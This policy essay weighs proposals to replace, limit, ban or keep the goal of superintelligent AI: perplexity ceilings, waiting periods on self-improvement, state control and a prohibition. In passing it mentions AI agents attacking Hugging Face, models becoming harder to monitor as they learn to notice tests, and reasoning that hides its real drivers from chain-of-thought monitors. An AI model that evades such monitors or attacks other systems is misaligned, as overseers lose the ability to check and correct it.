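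A bomb cannot resist the people who made it, either. Scientists on the Manhattan Project did worry that the first test might set the atmosphere on fire. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist there, later recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk that. But they were able to calculate the risk from known physics, and they concluded that the fire could not spread. Researchers have no comparable calculation for a superintelligent machine.

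### Washington and Beijing start talking

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States announced talks with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments, in which the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Given Trump's new vocabulary, the American name probably doesn't mean that the United States wanted to discuss more advanced AI than China did.

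Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. Neither government has promised to refrain from building any AI system.

Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected modest results from the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely reason to use it. Each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said that China remains close enough to think it can catch up, which makes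 cooperation harder.

Even a modest channel could stop a dangerous misunderstanding. If several hundred American AI agents attacked a Chinese company the way OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect an act of war. A prompt call would give them another explanation, though they might not believe it.

### What state control would change

Some people want governments to take over the most advanced AI work because they don't trust companies to do it safely. A state could remove some commercial pressure. It could merge several developers into one project, which would end the race between them, and it could pause without losing customers.

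A government programme might also replace a race between companies with a more hostile one between states. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams with an enmity of 1 can be about as likely to cause a disaster as five teams with an enmity of 0.5. Nationalising the American companies would therefore do little to reduce the risk of disaster if the government feared a Chinese victory twice as much as the companies fear each other's.

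Secrecy would probably increase. Outsiders know about the accidents of 2026 largely because companies disclosed them, and a military laboratory could classify similar reports. Secrecy is already a problem in the government's work with private developers. In September a coalition of advocacy groups objected to a confidential process and asked Trump to publish the framework under which the government reviews frontier models before release (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

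The Manhattan Project shows how secrecy can also cause danger inside a programme. Richard Feynman, then a physicist at Los Alamos, recalled that staff at the plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were storing uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction. Their superiors had not told them enough about the bomb for them to know what was dangerous. Feynman went there and explained the danger, and the plant changed its methods. In a secret AI programme, the team running a model might similarly not know what another team had seen it do in tests.

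Secrecy between states adds another risk, because satellites can't measure a model's abilities the way they can count missile silos. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that two governments could therefore disagree about which was stronger, and each might enter a crisis expecting to win.

Tighter security is a better argument for state control. Intelligence agencies have more experience than technology companies in vetting staff and guarding against foreign spies, and if a rival could not steal a model, the leader could slow down with less fear of being overtaken. But Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy of an American one. Katzke and Futerman add that severe security rules might drive away talented researchers, and that gathering all the work in one place would give an enemy a single target.

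State control could make the work faster or slower. A government can give a project first claim on chips and electricity and exempt it from planning rules, and the commission wanted its AGI programme to have this kind of national priority. But state programmes often choose the wrong technology and keep paying for it, and state control might take away the freedom to try many methods, which has helped the companies. A slower project would be safer only if rivals slowed down too, or if it used the extra time to work out how to control the AI.

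A state is also the only organisation that could order every developer in its territory to stop, including itself. Officials would find that order hardest to give in a situation like the one the Manhattan Project's leaders faced in 1945, when the money had been spent, the bomb was almost ready and people were already discussing a new use for it.

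## Proposals to replace, limit or forbid the goal

Some critics of human-level AI as a goal want developers to aim at other things. Some developers would keep the goal but limit how far or how fast anyone may pursue it. Others would forbid work on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and others would leave the goal as it is. Each group accepts different parts of the case against the goal.

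| Response | What its supporters accept | What they reject or can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the goal | Naming a goal steers money, people and designs | That human-level AI is a definite target |
| Limit it | Competition lowers caution, and the systems may be hard to control | That preparation must fall short, provided it gets enough time |
| Forbid it for now | Competition, poor control and weak preparation together make the goal too dangerous | That anyone is close to reaching it |
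| Keep it | At most, that the goal brings powerful AI sooner | That competition makes developers less careful, or that the danger outweighs the benefits |

A ban depends on the first premise more than the other responses do, because officials cannot enforce a ban on a machine they cannot recognise.

### Other uses for the same computers

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would replace AGI with many specific goals and let more people help choose them. Universities, conferences and funders could start now, without a new law, by asking applicants what a system is for and how anyone would know that it worked. But frontier developers pay for their own research, so they could ignore the proposal.

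Mark Zuckerberg addressed those developers on 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down. He advised them to commit the "significant majority of compute" to serving people rather than "racing towards recursive self-improvement" (Barmann, 2026, *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*). He said Meta had already made this commitment, according to *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026). A significant majority could mean 60% or 95%, and outsiders cannot easily check the actual share.

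Zuckerberg accepts part of the fourth premise, that one version of the goal leads to dangerous systems. He rejects the third because he thinks users and lawsuits will punish careless laboratories. He hasn't given up on superintelligence. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he predicts that people will be using it within a few years and calls invention its primary purpose.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute proposed in Townhall that President Trump convene a second accord, in which each frontier developer would devote at least 75% of its computing power to serving businesses, researchers and ordinary Americans. The outside evaluators already working inside the companies could check that they comply. Thayer cites an estimate that developers now use less than 40% for inference, which means running finished models, and he treats the rest as a race towards recursive self-improvement.

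That division is too crude, because much of the rest goes into training models that customers will use, and AI agents that do AI research also run on inference. A company could therefore automate its research while its inference share rose.

A limit set as a fixed share of computing also becomes less strict as companies grow. Suppose a developer cut the share it uses for everything except inference from 60% to 25%. If its total computing doubled every year, that 25% would match the original 60% in absolute terms after about 15 months. In Gan's scenario, even an 8% share for capability research left a 49% chance of catastrophe, so a 25% allowance would leave most of the danger.

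Thayer also wants the Genesis Mission to cure cancer before Trump's term ends in January 2029. He thinks this is "very doable", partly because developers have committed $2.4 billion worth of computing to the mission. Computing may speed up the search for drugs, but doctors still need years to see whether patients live longer. The mission could also produce general ability as a by-product, even though it was meant to replace that goal.

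### OpenAI's limit relative to people

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed two principles for the industry. One would limit how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. This limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The other would set a series of capability thresholds that a developer could pass only by demonstrating adequate safeguards. The conditions for the first threshold would focus on monitorability, roughly whether people can tell what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as their capabilities have grown.

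OpenAI largely accepts the third premise. It wants shared standards so that cautious developers don't fall behind less cautious ones, and it complains that it paused work in September without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable rules.

A limit relative to people would be hard to measure. OpenAI's preferred metric, perplexity, is based on how well a model predicts text, and it can't be used to tell how far a model's thinking exceeds a person's. In 2022 Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues compared people with language models at predicting the next piece of text, and the people did worse than even one of the smallest versions of GPT-3. That model was above human level by this metric, though it was still bad at arithmetic.

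It is also unclear which people count. If human abilities include what someone can do with an AI assistant, every improvement in the assistant raises the limit on the next model. In a post reproduced by NDTV Profit, Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

OpenAI does not say who would check compliance, though it did three years earlier. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an annual cap on the growth of AI capability, backed by an international authority like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. The authority would have inspected any project above a certain level of capability or computing power and tracked the project's use of chips and electricity.

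The 2026 post also includes OpenAI's strongest condition on its own goal, that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. But OpenAI would decide whether building a particular system meant surrendering that control, just as it decides whether a rival qualifies for its old promise to step aside.

### Pachocki's ceiling

Eight days before that post, Pachocki had proposed a more concrete limit. Developers would use perplexity and other measurements to set a common ceiling, and promise not to cross it until people became better at understanding and monitoring AI. Free Press Journal reports that an industry standard would set the first ceiling and specify what developers must achieve before exceeding it. Further ceilings would follow.

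Pachocki's example of such an achievement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct. These monitors are much less useful if the written reasoning leaves out what is driving the model's behaviour. He expects methods for checking alignment to get worse as models become better at noticing tests. He also expects AI to help with monitoring, but probably not fast enough to match the possible acceleration in pretraining.

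He had already published a call for slower progress in September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* quotes his view that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

A ceiling based on loss has a practical advantage over one based on hacking ability. Developers measure loss throughout pretraining and can often forecast it, so they would know they were approaching the limit before the model was finished. Testers can measure hacking ability only once they have a model capable of some hacking.

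The proposal still lacks most of the details a developer would need to follow it. Pachocki did not set an initial limit or a date, according to PYMNTS. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that he didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, as The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes, so outsiders cannot reproduce them without OpenAI's help.

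A ceiling would also give companies a reason to cheat by making their models look less capable than they are, whereas a leaderboard encourages the opposite. A company could leave most computer code out of pretraining and add it at a later stage. The base model would then score badly on a test made of code, even though the finished model might program as well as ever.

Even an honest company could make large gains under the ceiling through later training. If thezvi reads OpenAI's chart correctly, a ceiling slightly above GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025.

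### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei wants a law that covers at least risk assessments, outside testing, employee-level access for evaluators, a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and the overall pace of frontier AI. The law would let the government block a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it to the public.

Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make later frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study each new model before it influenced the next.

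The previous model could continue the research during the wait, so the total delay would be shorter than the sum of the waiting periods. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. The table gives median estimates for both milestones, which Lifland warns are highly uncertain.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
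|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's current rule) | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's proposed law) | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland supports the longer wait but thinks it is far too short, since he believes making superintelligence safe would take many years. His estimate is also generous because he assumes that the law starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company could release ten modest upgrades and argue that none was significant.

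The law would need evaluators inside the company, partly because inspectors would have to see which models its researchers use and for what. thezvi doubts that the other requirements would have much force unless Amodei explains who decides whether a risk assessment is good enough. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law, SB 53, and kept a separate internal policy. A company could do the same under a federal law and put its real decisions in the policy that officials don't read.

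Under Amodei's proposal, states could still pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the federal law would still have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness.

Anthropic has also avoided committing itself to Amodei's call to pace the frontier. According to thezvi, the company wrote in its investor filing that the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Lawyers put such sentences in filings to prevent lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence of bad faith, but it is a good reason to want a law.

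### A ban until scientists agree

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The introduction refers to the "stated goal" of many leading AI companies to build superintelligence within a decade.

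The signatories included the AI researchers Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the last two of whom won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon also signed. More than 100,000 other people eventually signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

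The ban proposed in the statement would leave human-level AI legal. The statement defines superintelligence as a system that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so a company could still build a machine that equalled a good lawyer or programmer. If that machine could also do AI research, the company might use it to reach the forbidden level quickly. The statement doesn't set a rule for recognising a project heading there, or explain who would decide whether scientists agreed and the public had consented.

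Some critics want to stop sooner. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought Amodei's first essay amounted to slowing down to 50 km/h, but revised his estimate to 85 after reading the second. For the sake of argument, Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would total 84 days.

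Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and was determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. His position is more flexible than the statement, because it allows that a ban in one country might only change who builds the AI.

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, values the benefits, and believes that companies can build it safely. If every country agreed to pause, only the fear about authoritarian states would disappear, so thezvi wants him to say whether he would support such a pause. His answer would show whether his real disagreement is about China or about the danger of AI.

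### The case for keeping the goal

Zuckerberg's main argument for keeping the goal is that superintelligence will help people invent things, such as new drugs, and that everyone should have access to it. He thinks history gives little reason to hope that an absolute power will provide for everybody. A body strong enough to stop every AI project in the world would have enormous power, and supporters of a ban have not fully answered this objection.

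Zuckerberg is less convincing about delay. Business Today's *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg says AI labs don’t need to slow down* quotes his warning that a policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership. But Meta had just delayed its own Muse model by several months to work on safety and security. A law would slow every American developer, not just Meta, but Meta's delay still suggests that a company can lose a few months and recover.

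Nvidia's Jensen Huang sees safety as an engineering problem rather than a legal one, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He argues that people can control AI because they build it, and that the market will hold careless companies to account. Engineers do have to solve the technical problems, but people also built the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and liability gives a company little reason to prevent damage that would cost far more than the company is worth.

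Other opponents suspect that the proposed limits would protect the companies proposing them. In a post summarised by Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, argues that regulation would let companies with many lawyers write the rules and keep newcomers out. He also complains that Amodei wrote nothing about how to align the officials in charge. That is an exaggeration, since Amodei wants a defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but Amodei has not explained what would happen if the officials ignored it.

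Some limits favour the leading companies, and others help their rivals. Audits and resident evaluators take up a larger share of a small company's budget, so they favour incumbents. A waiting period for frontier models would slow the leaders and give their rivals time to catch up. Pachocki's ceiling would do both, because rivals could catch up with OpenAI but not overtake it.

Some critics doubt that AI leaders want limits. When Anthropic suggested a slowdown in June, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks accused the company of wanting the government to save people from it, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. The researcher Gary Marcus called the suggestion rhetoric that required no sacrifice from the company before a sale of shares. Anthropic has since accepted some real delay, which weakens Marcus's charge. Sacks's complaint still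 has some merit because Anthropic continues to build the technology it warns about.

### What researchers and the public want

AI researchers are less supportive of a halt than the public seems to be. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked researchers about AGI in its 2025 survey, and the Pew Research Center asked experts and the public about regulation. Gallup and the Future of Life Institute surveyed American adults.

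| Survey | Who answered | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI, March 2025 | 475 people, mostly academics | Halting research aimed at AGI until there are full safety and control mechanisms | 70% opposed a halt |
| AAAI, March 2025 | The same people | Whether to put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI | 77% put the balance first |
| Pew, April 2025 | 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts | Whether government regulation of AI is likelier to go too far or not far enough | 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worried more that it would not go far enough |
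| Gallup, 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or developing it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | Whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable |

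Most of the AAAI respondents wanted something other than the companies' direct pursuit of AGI, and 82% thought that AGI should be publicly owned if private companies developed it. But they opposed halting research until "full" safety mechanisms existed. Some may have wanted much more safety work but opposed the halt because they thought "full" mechanisms were an impossible standard. The respondents were volunteers, so they may not represent the field.

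An earlier survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, of 2,778 researchers in 2023, found no agreement on how fast AI should progress. About 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic, 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster progress.

Gallup's poll is the most useful of the public polls for judging support for limits, because its question mentioned a downside of them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, mentioned none in its poll, and few people would object to waiting for proof of safety if they aren't told what they might lose. Its 64% also combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it under conditions. None of these polls asked whether Americans would still want to wait if China went ahead.

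These surveys took place before the attack on Hugging Face. Since then, more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories have signed an open letter asking the industry to slow down, according to Townhall. Thayer also cites a September poll in which most respondents, Trump voters included, favoured an immediate halt to developing superintelligence. He doesn't name the pollster or quote the question, so the poll is poor evidence of how far opinion has moved.

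### What a rule could apply to

A law against aiming at human-level AI would be easy to evade. A company could announce that it was building a better programming assistant, train the same model on the same data, and obtain the same abilities. Officials would have to prove what its managers intended. A useful rule therefore has to apply to something inspectors can observe.

Most laws define frontier models by how much computing went into training them, according to the think tank Third Way. A company knows this figure before training starts, and chips and electricity bills provide evidence of it. A perplexity limit would also cover smaller models that better methods have made as capable as larger ones.

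Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that individual models are a poor target for regulation because powerful systems now combine several models with other software. Governments could instead regulate how people use AI, but that can be just as burdensome, since every hospital or bank that uses a model may have to prove that it complies.

Regulators could instead limit the danger itself. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project favours this in principle and gives the example of a law allowing each company less than a 1% existential risk per month. Such a law would cover any company, whatever its goal or methods. But 1% a month adds up to about 11% a year, which few people would accept, and no assessor can currently tell a 1% risk from a 3% one. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the system would need more preparation and be difficult to run well.

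Amodei's waiting period applies to a company's use of a new model to improve later models, which is easier to observe than its goal. It would cover a search company that developed a very capable model by accident as well as a laboratory that set out to build one. Auditors would still have to separate AI research from ordinary programming, and an engineer who speeds up a company's software may be doing both.

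No single measure is likely to be enough. A regulator could use training compute or loss as a simple first check to decide when a company must test its model, including for abilities the company never wanted. The test results could then determine whether the company may release the model, connect it to tools or use it in research. This would cover general systems that arise as by-products, provided that the first check was sensitive enough to catch them.

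Stated goals would still help a regulator with few inspectors decide where to send them first. A company that has set a date for an automated AI researcher is an obvious choice. Punishing companies for announcing such plans would remove this early warning, because companies could stop announcing them and carry on with the work.
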